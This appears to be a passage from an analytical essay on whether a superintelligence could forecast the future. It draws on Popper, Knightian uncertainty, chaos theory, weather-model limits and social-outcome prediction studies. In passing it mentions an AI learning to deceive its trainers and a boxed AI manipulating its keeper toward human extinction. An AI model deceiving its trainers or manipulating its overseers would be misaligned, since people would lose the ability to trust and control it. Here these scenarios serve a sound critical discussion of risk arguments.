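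### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, applies the argument to technology. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, he considers somebody in 1900 trying to forecast how people would produce energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could be a source of power, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear energy.

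Being told about it might not have helped him much. If he had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming, he could have concluded that it would largely replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and that the planet would not warm. He would not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against it. (High construction costs also held nuclear power back, but he would not have known that either.)

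Deutsch's example depends heavily on its date. By 1914 H. G. Wells had published a novel about atomic bombs, drawing on what physicists had learned about radioactivity since 1900, though nobody could yet have said how to build one. People could foresee the discovery in outline well before they could foresee it in detail, and an outline may be enough for some purposes.

Deutsch accepts forecasts that follow from a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to change while still accounting for the facts, and he calls them predictions. Verne made one in *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. He reasoned that there must be a southern continent because icebergs break off glaciers, glaciers form on land, and there are far more icebergs in the far south than in the far north. Deutsch calls a forecast a prophecy if it claims to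 know something that depends on knowledge nobody has yet.

It can be hard to tell them apart. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars, but people might someday learn to move the planet and decide to do it. Deutsch still trusts the astronomers, because human life would have to change drastically before anyone could interfere with Mars. He doesn't trust similar forecasts about the Earth's atmosphere, which people are already changing.

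In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that Zender quotes in *The Unknowable Future*, Deutsch says that no good explanation can give even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. He therefore accepts a calculated chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred. The asteroid figure comes from a theory of orbits, and Deutsch sees no comparable theory behind Ord's estimate.

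### What the argument leaves open

Forecasters seldom need to know the full content of a discovery. In 1950 a doctor could reasonably have expected a polio vaccine before long without knowing how to make one. The programmers of a strong chess engine can't predict its moves, or they would be as good at chess as it is, but they can be nearly certain that it will beat them. Popper's logic applies to predicting how the vaccine is made or which moves the engine plays, but not to predicting that the vaccine will arrive or that the engine will win.

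Physical and logical limits are also predictable. Nielsen points out that a future superintelligence will not be able to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, break the laws of physics or solve the halting problem (deciding for every computer program whether it will ever stop). He adds that it probably won't find a fast general method for NP-complete problems, a large family of search problems whose solutions are easy to check. This last limit is less certain because it rests on an unproven conjecture.

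The rate of discovery can sometimes be forecast even when the discoveries themselves cannot. A company that runs 100 independent drug trials, each with a 10% chance of success, can expect about ten successes without knowing which drugs will work. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. MacIntyre himself accepts that scholars can explain why some periods produce more discoveries than others. A Popperian can answer that the 10% success rate is only a trend, and that a better way of choosing drugs would change it. So anyone forecasting the rate needs a reason to expect research to keep working roughly as it has.

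Popper's argument has a further gap that matters more for AI. It rules out a mind foreseeing its own discoveries, but not another mind's. People often make the same discovery independently, and *Progression of the Inevitable* lists many cases. Four scientists discovered vaccination before Edward Jenner, at least five people invented the electric telegraph, and two astronomers separately predicted the planet Neptune in the same year. Any of these people could have told the others what they were about to find. A superintelligence ahead of human science could forecast a good part of it in the same way.

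A greater intelligence that already had the knowledge would know what people were going to discover, but not necessarily when. In 1945 American physicists knew in detail what Soviet physicists still had to learn to build an atomic bomb. But in the summer of 1949 American intelligence analysts thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely be ready in mid-1953. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the American project, tested one in August 1949.

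Inventing things before humans do would itself be a source of power. A mind that had already come up with humanity's next twenty inventions could build them, sell them or keep them secret, and would have little need to forecast them. But it still could not foresee its own next twenty. It could predict human history best if it did not intervene, because once it used its discoveries to transform the world, the future would come to depend on discoveries it had not yet made.

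### Risk and uncertainty

If Deutsch is right that some events have no knowable probability, planners face what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty. *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) distinguishes this from risk, where people can measure the chances. A champagne maker, for example, knows from experience roughly how many bottles will burst, so he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Uncertainty arises when a case is so unusual that there are no similar cases to count, as when a businessman has to judge whether the public will want something that nobody has sold before.

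Often people facing this second situation can't even list what might happen. MacIntyre describes a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg in which a fairly good player can win as the South, although Robert E. Lee, a far better general, lost the real battle. The player knows from the start which units will take part, how long the battle will last and how far the battlefield extends, whereas Lee did not know that he was fighting the Battle of Gettysburg. In his interview with Deutsch, Walker mentions a similar distinction that Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, made between small worlds, where people can plan for every possibility in advance, and large ones, where they have to deal with events as they arise. Savage thought that his theory made sense only in small worlds.

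Many Bayesians reply that anyone who has to act relies on probabilities, whether he admits it or not. For example, someone who cares only about his average loss and pays $10 to avoid losing $1,000 acts as if the chance of that loss were at least 1%. This shows that his choice is consistent with some probability, but not that he had evidence for one.

Knightian uncertainty isn't a reason to do nothing, either. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 100. It is worth buying, on average, if the chance of the loss is above 5%. A planner who knows only that the chance is between 1% and 40% can't calculate whether to buy it, so his decision depends on the rule he adopts. He will buy it if his rule is to limit the worst outcome, but not if his rule is to wait for proof of danger.

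The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) that people who disagree about this talk past each other because some report the probability their own model gives, while others first adjust for the chance that the model has left out something important. Suppose a researcher reports her model's figure, a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone. A colleague who always adjusts for unknowns thinks she is claiming to have thought of everything, and stops listening. When he answers that nobody has good grounds for such a forecast, she thinks he means the chance is tiny, and asks what evidence could make him so sure.

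Ngo advises people who worry about AI to make claims that others can assess whether or not they accept Knight's distinction. An example would be an account of how an AI system might learn to deceive the people training it, because a critic can look for mistakes in the account without agreeing on a probability. One reader suggested also naming the conditions under which a model would break down. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development might say that he is assuming AI systems can do research cheaply and in parallel, and that he would drop the forecast if they can't. Another reader thought this missed the deepest kind of uncertainty, which is whether an idea like AI "bootstrapping" itself will turn out to be a useful way to describe what happens.

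An exact-looking number can have very little behind it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, explains how he arrived at 2% for the chance that a superintelligent AI kills all humans. He took the geometric mean of 50%, which he thought his most worried friends would consider sane, and 0.1%, which the rest of his friends might accept:

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.001} \approx 0.022$$

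He called this a rigorous Bayesian method that would make both camps sneer at him equally. The figure is an average of his friends' opinions and adds no evidence about AI.

### Agnosticism about AI

The economist Tyler Cowen starts from Knight's kind of uncertainty. In March 2023 he wrote on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, that nobody is good at predicting the long-run effects of a radically new technology. People who saw the first printing presses had no idea what printing would do to Europe. Cowen considers existential catastrophe from AI a distant possibility, but he thinks the same of every other specific future anyone can describe. He therefore prefers "radical agnosticism" to arguing with pessimists on their own terms.

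He still favored going ahead. He thought the unusual stability Americans had grown up with was ending anyway, so they couldn't stay safe by keeping things as they were. He also pointed out that people were right to use fire even though nobody foresaw its full effects. He supported work to make AI safer, as with any other technology.

Some agnostics defend this outlook with arguments from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher and historian. Hume held that people learn what causes what only from experience. Pure reasoning can establish the angles of a triangle, but not whether superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, because that is a question of cause and effect and nobody has any experience of superintelligence. In his *History of England*, Hume also kept finding that events which looked like one person's doing had depended on laws, markets, customs and luck. On this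 view, an argument about AI that leaves out China, Taiwan and American politics omits most of what will decide the outcome. These agnostics add that AI itself developed in a Humean way, since systems that learned from huge numbers of examples overtook systems programmed with rules of logic. They want more experiments on real AI systems and wider ranges of uncertainty around everybody's forecasts, but they do not want people to ignore the dangers.

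In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume advised that a man making plans should never "draw his arguments too fine, or connect too long a chain of consequences together". He limited this advice to particular affairs, and said that reasoning on general subjects can hardly be too fine as long as it is sound. Both sides can therefore quote him, since Yudkowsky believes he is describing a general fact about very capable minds, while his critics think he is telling a story about one particular future.

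People sometimes have experience with the parts of something even when they have none with the whole. Nobody had set off a uranium bomb before the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The physicists were confident enough to use the design without a full test because they had measured how uranium behaves and the bomb was a simple arrangement of it. A Humean can accept this case. We can likewise ask which steps of any argument for or against danger from AI somebody has observed. Yudkowsky adds, in his dialogue about the investment fund, that extrapolating from past experience also requires a theory.

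Within days, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accused Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which goes from "nobody has any idea what will happen" to "so it will be fine". Alexander gave the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. The outcome would be extremely uncertain, but nobody would find that reassuring. He also argued that somebody who knows nothing about a statement, not even what its words mean, should give it a probability of 50%, so a person who gives it much less must be relying on something besides ignorance.

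The starship example shows that we can't infer safety from uncertainty. The 50% rule is less useful, because its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and total ignorance doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low. For example, "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" exclude one another, so they can't all have a probability of 50%.

Cowen can fairly reply that he never said AI would be fine, only that standing still was not an option and that people had been right to go ahead with fire and printing. But this argument is a base-rate forecast from past technologies. It may be a good one, but it goes well beyond agnosticism because it assumes that AI resembles fire and printing more than it resembles the starship.

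### Doubt on both sides

Aaronson made a version of the same mistake and has since written about it. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said that he knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI but that it could plausibly take thousands of years. He thought he was expressing radical uncertainty, but he now thinks he demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change. He concludes that one must never use ignorance as an excuse to assume, in practice, that everything will stay roughly the same.

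Aaronson doesn't believe he missed a principle that would have let him predict what happened, and he notes that Yudkowsky did not foresee it either. But in 2014 he thought that somebody should be able to build a much better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying. The machine learning researcher Misha Belkin, commenting on Aaronson's post, recalled that specialists around 2010 thought they understood the theory of learning fairly well, and that the theory seemed to rule out such progress with any method in sight.

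The assumption that nothing will change becomes less reliable over longer periods. Suppose that each year brings a 3% chance of an upheaval that transforms ordinary life. Somebody who expects next year to be normal has a 97% chance of being right, but the chance that the next thirty years will all be normal is only about 40% (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40).

Popper's argument therefore doesn't favor modest forecasts over dramatic ones. Malthus, who is used as an example of why nobody can predict new knowledge, made the mistake of assuming there wouldn't be much of it. The physicist Albert Michelson assumed the same in 1894 when he declared, in a remark Zender quotes, that scientists had already found all the more important fundamental laws of physics. Quantum theory began in 1900, and Einstein published special relativity in 1905.

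The claim that AI's effects will be slow is also a forecast about something new, because it depends on what AI systems will learn to do and on what people will invent to use or restrain them. Narayanan and Kapoor support it with evidence about how slowly factories adopted electricity, so it is better supported than a bare assumption that life will go on as usual. But that evidence is a pattern in how past technologies spread, and Popper's warning about trends applies to it as much as to any curve that points towards superintelligence.

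Optimists need to forecast new knowledge as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, where sooner or later somebody draws a black one that destroys civilization. Deutsch objects that each good discovery reduces the number of black balls, because knowledge protects people even from dangers they haven't thought of, so he wants research to go faster. He may be right, and he can point to past civilizations that a little more knowledge about hygiene or irrigation would have saved. But his conclusion depends on forecasting the combined effect of discoveries nobody has made, which is the sort of estimate he tells Ord not to make.

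Doubt also puts a floor under low estimates. A consistent forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, because otherwise she could improve her forecast at once by moving it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that new evidence will one day convince her that the risk from AI is at least 5%, then today's estimate can't be below

$$0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

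or half a percent. Somebody who puts the risk at one in a million must be almost certain that no future evidence will change her mind, and that is a strange thing for an agnostic to believe. The same calculation limits how close to 100% a pessimist can go.

Nielsen gives three reasons why strong arguments about whether AI could cause human extinction are hard to produce. One is that the most convincing argument that AI could kill everyone would describe exactly how, in steps others could check, but working instructions would themselves be dangerous. Responsible people therefore keep their accounts vague, and critics then dismiss them as vague. Nielsen thinks people should be grateful for the vagueness.

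A convincing argument also tends to change what people do, as in Nielsen's example of the burning atmosphere. Similarly, as the evidence on climate change improved, governments and companies invested in renewable energy. Its use has typically grown by about 15% a year, while fossil fuel use has grown by a few percent at most. Such reactions are partly why Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom", which he thinks encourages people at AI companies to talk as if their own choices did not affect the outcome.

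His last reason is Popper's argument in another form. If a human can describe a plan in detail, then it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to think of it, so nobody can write down in advance the plans that only a superintelligence could devise. This is just as much a problem for people who think AI is safe, since they would have to rule out plans they can't imagine.

Nielsen takes AI risk seriously, and anyone with a weak case could use his three reasons for the lack of a detailed scenario as an excuse. Someone who believed that a new particle accelerator would destroy the world could also say that the details were too dangerous to publish. The lack of a detailed scenario is therefore poor evidence that AI is safe and no evidence that it is dangerous.

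## The case that people already forecast nearly as well as the world allows

Popper's argument covers discoveries that nobody has made yet. Much of what a planner needs to foresee is more ordinary, such as who will win an election or whether a government will fall, and predicting it doesn't require knowing future discoveries. But chance may play a large part in these events, in which case even a superintelligence might forecast them only slightly better than people do.

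In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real tasks allow AI to outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They attribute its advantage in chess to speed. A person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves, but most work doesn't require such fast calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many other tasks have high irreducible error, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets.

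They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will be no better than people at persuading someone to act against his own interests. Tournaments between people and AI systems can test the forecasting prediction directly.

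Narayanan and Kapoor consider people's poor calibration a minor weakness, but they admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for it. Suppose people say 90% for events that happen 80% of the time. Their average Brier score is 0.17, while the irreducible error is 0.16. An AI system that said 80% would win by 0.01 without knowing more about politics than the people did. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow people simple tools, and a formula that turns every 90% into 80% is a very simple tool, the fairest test of the prediction would probably correct the people's calibration before comparing scores.

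Their definition of irreducible error is a bigger problem. They attribute it to the inherent randomness of the event, but it also depends on what information forecasters can get. A week before an election, most voters have made up their minds, and forecasters remain unsure mainly because they can't ask everybody. So if forecasters have long failed to improve, they may have reached the limit of what can be predicted, or they may just all have the same information.

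### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Chaos theory gives a reason to expect limits on prediction that no mind can overcome. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply that this would require perfect measurements, which nobody can make. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so approximate knowledge of the present does not allow even rough predictions of the distant future.

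If the error starts at δ and grows at a rate λ, it reaches δe^(λt) after a time *t*. Setting this equal to Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, gives the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead anyone can forecast the system before the errors grow too large for the forecast to be useful:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)$$

Here *T* is the horizon, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which tiny errors grow. A cleverer forecaster can reduce δ by designing better instruments. But because *T* depends on the logarithm of δ, each tenfold reduction in δ adds the same amount of time to the horizon, about 2.3/λ.

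AI Impacts works through an example with a simplified pinball machine. A ball moves without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimeters, and the gap *L* between any two disks is 5 centimeters. Suppose the forecaster's estimate of the ball's path is off by a small distance. Because a disk's surface is curved, the real ball and the predicted ball hit it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least

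$$\frac{2L}{R} = \frac{2 \times 5}{2} = 5$$

An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, grows to about 2.4 centimeters after 12 bounces (5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ meters). That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by fewer than nine bounces (ln(10⁶)/ln 5 ≈ 8.6).

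Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow a forecast of about 22 bounces, not the 12 that AI Impacts treats as a limit for any intelligence. AI Impacts says the principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. But the principle matters less for heavier objects, and for an 80-gram ball moving at a meter per second it would allow a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ meters. In practice, the vibrating atoms on the surfaces of the ball and the disks would spoil the forecast much sooner. The correction hardly weakens the argument, because measuring the ball's position over a million times more precisely adds only about ten bounces.

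People still get very good at pinball. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so it spends little time in the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games to show how much room there can be above human skill. In tic-tac-toe there is none, because most people learn as children to force a draw. In chess there was a lot, and computers now play much better than people. In pinball a computer might react faster or aim better, but it couldn't plan through a long series of bounces either.

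The horizon formula is simpler than most real systems. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out in *Predictability* that λ is an average and that errors grow faster at some times than at others. In one version of a standard model of convection, the horizon averaged about 10.8 units of time and mostly stayed within two units of that. In a more irregular version, it averaged 8.2 but typically varied by more than four. A forecaster who could recognize when errors grow slowly would know when to trust a long forecast, so skill can still help somewhat even when nobody can change the average.

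### How far ahead people can forecast the weather

Meteorologists have good models of the atmosphere, so they can look for the limit by running a model twice from almost the same starting state and seeing how long the two runs stay similar. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang and Emanuel, 2019) reports experiments of this kind with very detailed European and American models. Useful forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics currently reach about ten days ahead. Making the errors in the starting state ten times smaller would extend that by up to five days.

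By the horizon formula, gaining five days from a tenfold improvement means that errors double about every day and a half. Meteorologists don't expect each further tenfold improvement to add another five days, as the formula seems to imply, because smaller errors in the atmosphere grow faster. Suppose an error takes four days to grow from the size of a storm to the size of a continent, two days to reach the size of a storm from something smaller, one day for the step before that, and so on. However small the error is at first, it will reach the size of a continent in less than eight days, because 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … never exceeds 8. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it puts a limit on weather forecasts that better measurements can't extend.

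idw's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024) separately estimates that forecasters would reach this limit if they reduced the uncertainty in the starting state by 80 to 90 percent, which would let them forecast four or five days further ahead. If both estimates are right, people can already forecast about two-thirds as far ahead as anyone ever could. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well, though people needed satellites, supercomputers and decades of research to get this far.

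The meteorologists Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). They used GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from weather records for 1979 to 2015. They ran a forecast from each of 732 starting times in 2020, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times for each forecast. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, but they cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather, and these forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days.

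Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing what the weather would do. The adjusted states also may not have been much closer to the truth. A chaotic model responds strongly to tiny changes, so a search that uses the later weather can find a change that steers the model towards it, even if the real atmosphere never started that way. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They conclude that the adjustments partly corrected the measurements and partly compensated for GraphCast's faults. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state, which requires no hindsight about the particular day, reduced GraphCast's error by only 1 or 2%.

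AI models may also be poorly suited to finding how far ahead weather can be forecast, because they don't reproduce the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With shorter steps, the growth of small errors was closer to that in physical models, but the forecasts got worse. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version for only 2.0. In a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, AI models trained on the full data behaved most like the system itself, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of models trained only on the slow variables at coarse intervals.

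*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) finds that four more recent AI weather models also miss the rapid early growth of very small errors. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this omission may be accurate, because small motions may affect large ones less than meteorologists have thought. Their experiment can't settle this, and according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), nobody has yet systematically examined whether AI models can reveal how predictable a complex system is.

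AI models can forecast the weather well using about 40 years of past records. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who discovered the butterfly effect, had doubted that anyone could forecast well from past weather alone, and a later estimate put the records required at 10³⁰ years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the older studies assumed a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and copy what came next, but such days almost never occur. Neural networks learn a general rule for how weather changes, and can apply what they learn in one region to another. The estimate may have been reasonable for the method it assumed, but it was a poor guide to what other methods could do. Anyone who infers a limit on forecasting from the failure of the methods tried so far could be making the same mistake.

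### Running history more than once

In Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran the same contest among pop songs several times to see whether it turned out the same way, which nobody can do with an election. Their website let 14,341 visitors listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned the others at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

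All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and the same kind of audience, but they produced different hits. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in the top five for quality had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five for downloads. When the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made earlier choices easier to see, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

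This is good evidence of irreducible error, because the researchers could compare several outcomes from the same starting conditions. A forecaster who knew exactly how much people liked each song on its own would still have failed to pick many of the hits. But the size of the error depends on when the forecaster has to predict. Early downloads attract more downloads, so someone who watched the first few hundred visitors could probably have done much better than someone who had to predict before the site opened.

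The experiment also shows how someone with influence can avoid having to forecast. In a later version, Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the popularity rankings partway through. Many of the songs falsely presented as popular then became popular, although the best songs gradually recovered. A record company able to change the rankings would have had less need to predict hits, at least among songs of middling quality.

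### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes. It used a study that has followed thousands of American families with children born around 2000, mostly in large cities. The organizers gave researchers the study's data from each child's birth to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. The organizers then scored the predictions against outcomes they had kept secret. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 160 teams took part, using methods that ranged from models based on social theory to algorithms that began with a great many variables.

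Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, look closely at the grades. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and could train their algorithms on 2,121 children whose grades they knew. The best algorithm scored 0.19 on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means doing no better than guessing the average grade for everybody. Because the scale is based on squared error, the algorithm's typical miss was √(1 − 0.19), or 90%, as large as the typical miss from guessing the average. The teams did no better with most of the other outcomes, and the organizers reported that even the best entries were only slightly better than a simple model that used four pieces of information.

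A low score could mean that the children were unpredictable or that the algorithms were bad. Lundberg and colleagues separate the two possibilities by splitting the squared error, much as the Brier score is split, into irreducible error and the forecaster's own error, which they call learning error. Among children who gave identical answers to all 12,942 questions, irreducible error is how much their grades would still differ from the group's average, and learning error is how far the algorithm's prediction is from that average. An algorithm can't learn these averages directly, because even if every question had only two possible answers, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, and almost every child would have a unique one. It has to estimate which differences matter from only 2,121 children. So part of the failure may be learning error, which a better algorithm or a larger study could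 reduce.

To find out what the algorithms had missed, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose child's grades were far from the best algorithm's prediction. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly after the last survey, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. During the term that average covered, he attended online school from the basement, where he played video games. His mother then made him work upstairs, and his grades recovered.

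No forecaster could have known about these events when Charles and Bella were nine. Other surprises came from the limits of the survey. Lola did better than the algorithm predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbor had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble, and nobody had asked about neighbors. Hennessey answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. A person who knew either girl well might have made a better forecast than the algorithm did.

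These are explanations after the fact, and many children lose a parent without dropping out of school. It is more telling that 114 interviews with 73 people turned up no short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Different things mattered in different families. To forecast well, an observer would have to know a lot about each child, and still could not foresee a death or a change of rooms six years ahead.

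The Challenge supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that irreducible error can be high, but not their claim that trained people are close to the limit, because nobody asked teachers or relatives to predict the same children's grades. It also covers only a single six-year span. The same algorithms might have done much better with each child's grades from the previous term.

### How close people are to the limits

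Critics of the chaos argument say that it proves too much. The argument is that plans require predictions, that chaotic systems are common and that nobody can predict them for long. If this meant that a superintelligence couldn't plan well enough to change the world, it would also mean that humans couldn't, and humans have changed it a great deal. They did so by finding regular parts of the world, such as crops, metals and electric circuits, and building on them. To show that a superintelligence would do little better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities. It is hard to see how anyone could show this, and the proof would also have to allow for the discoveries that most people expect human scientists to keep making.

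The argument does work against plans that depend on a long chain of precise predictions. AI Impacts describes a common kind of story in which an AI system locked in a box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, which leads through many more steps to the end of humanity. At some point the chain would pass through something chaotic, and the system could not have calculated what came next. But AI Impacts acknowledges that few people who worry about AI rely on stories like this.

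According to AI Impacts, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, because detailed prediction fails and everyone must rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. On their view, an AI system might be no better at running a company than a human executive with AI advisers. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb is also hard, and that the Swedish data may only show that executives need charisma as well as intelligence. It expects a smaller gap between humans and a superintelligence than one might otherwise assume, but sees no reason to think the gap is close to zero.

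Sotala argues more generally that we can't infer from a limit on prediction how near people are to it. He accepts that noise accumulates and that looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. But he also cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, which lists weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. One explanation is feedback. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon finds out whether he was right, whereas an intelligence analyst may wait years for an answer or never get one.

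This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because geopolitical forecasting is part of an intelligence analyst's job. If analysts do badly because they get little feedback, training or an AI system that practiced on thousands of past questions could help them, but neither would help much if the reason is that politics is mostly noise. Shanteau's list doesn't show which explanation is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained people, so evidence that ordinary analysts forecast poorly doesn't contradict it.

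Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, points to tasks on which AI made progress after people seemed stuck. Its main example is predicting protein shapes, where earlier methods had leveled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. Neither task depends mainly on fast reactions, so speed in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense doesn't explain AI's success. The essay concludes that people can't tell how random the world is while their understanding of it is limited.

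The examples show that a long plateau in human performance is weak evidence of a limit, but they show less about elections. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and a theorem's proof doesn't depend on chance, so there was always an answer that a better method could reach. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who are using AI, which credits people with every improvement in AI. The objection is fair against their general claim that AI will not be more intelligent than people working with it, but their forecasting prediction compares AI with people who have only simple tools, so it could still turn out to be false.

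Some features of chaotic systems stay predictable long after the details become unpredictable. Forecasters can tell that next January in Chicago will be colder than July, even though they can't predict the temperature on a particular day. Boffetta and colleagues discuss an asteroid that moves chaotically between two much heavier planets. The planets stay predictable for much longer than the asteroid, although its very slight pull on them makes the whole system chaotic. A careless use of the horizon formula would suggest that the planets and the asteroid become unpredictable at the same time. In a simplified mathematical version, a forecaster who starts with an error of one part in ten billion loses track of the chaotic part after about 33 steps. The error in the regular part then grows only with the square root of time, and takes something like ten billion steps to become large.

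The same thing can happen with people, up to a point. If 100 million voters each decided by tossing a coin, nobody could predict any of their votes, but each candidate's share would almost certainly be within 0.02 percentage points of 50%. Real elections are much harder to forecast because voters don't decide independently. They react to the same news, and pollsters can make the same mistake about millions of them. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably, so a forecaster who has learned the usual pattern can't count on it to last.

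Planners can also cope with a short forecasting horizon by updating their forecasts as new information comes in. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather somewhat by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require adjusting the effort every day as new errors grew. The same approach may work in politics for a planner who can keep watching and responding. It doesn't help a forecaster who has to give a single probability, months in advance, that a particular leader will order an invasion. That outcome depends on one person's decision rather than an average over many, and the decision may depend on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is most plausible for such questions, even if people are far from the limit of what can be predicted on others.

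## When thinking is enough and when experiment is needed

Nielsen expects a superintelligence to make some discoveries just by thinking and to need experiments for others, as people do. A mathematician, for example, can settle some questions at her desk, but finding out whether a new drug damages the liver requires testing it. Nielsen offers a rule for telling which discoveries need experiments.

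### Three barriers to discovery

Nielsen describes an intellectual barrier, a resource barrier and an experimental barrier. The intellectual barrier is that the right idea may be hard to find, even for a superintelligence. Many problems in design and mathematics have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. For example, anyone can check whether two groups of numbers have equal sums by adding them up, but there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split 100 numbers into two groups. A mind could be far better than ours at such problems and still fail at most of them.

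The search for the Higgs boson faced the resource barrier because it needed an enormous accelerator. Intelligence might help raise the money, though. Nielsen is amused by the idea of a hedge fund that pays for the next accelerator, and thinks the success of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies suggests it could work.

To explain the experimental barrier, Nielsen imagines a mind with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power. It might deduce that molecules like DNA are possible. But many other chemistries are possible too, and the mind couldn't tell from the theory alone which of them evolved on Earth. That depends on contingent facts, which someone has to observe. Biologists are still finding whole systems in the body that nobody knew about. In 2015, for instance, two groups reported that the lining of the mouse brain contains lymphatic vessels, which anatomists had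 almost entirely overlooked.

Nielsen therefore concludes that thinking can achieve a lot where people have a very accurate theory that already includes the relevant facts, but stalls where contingent facts dominate, as in medicine, psychology and climate science.

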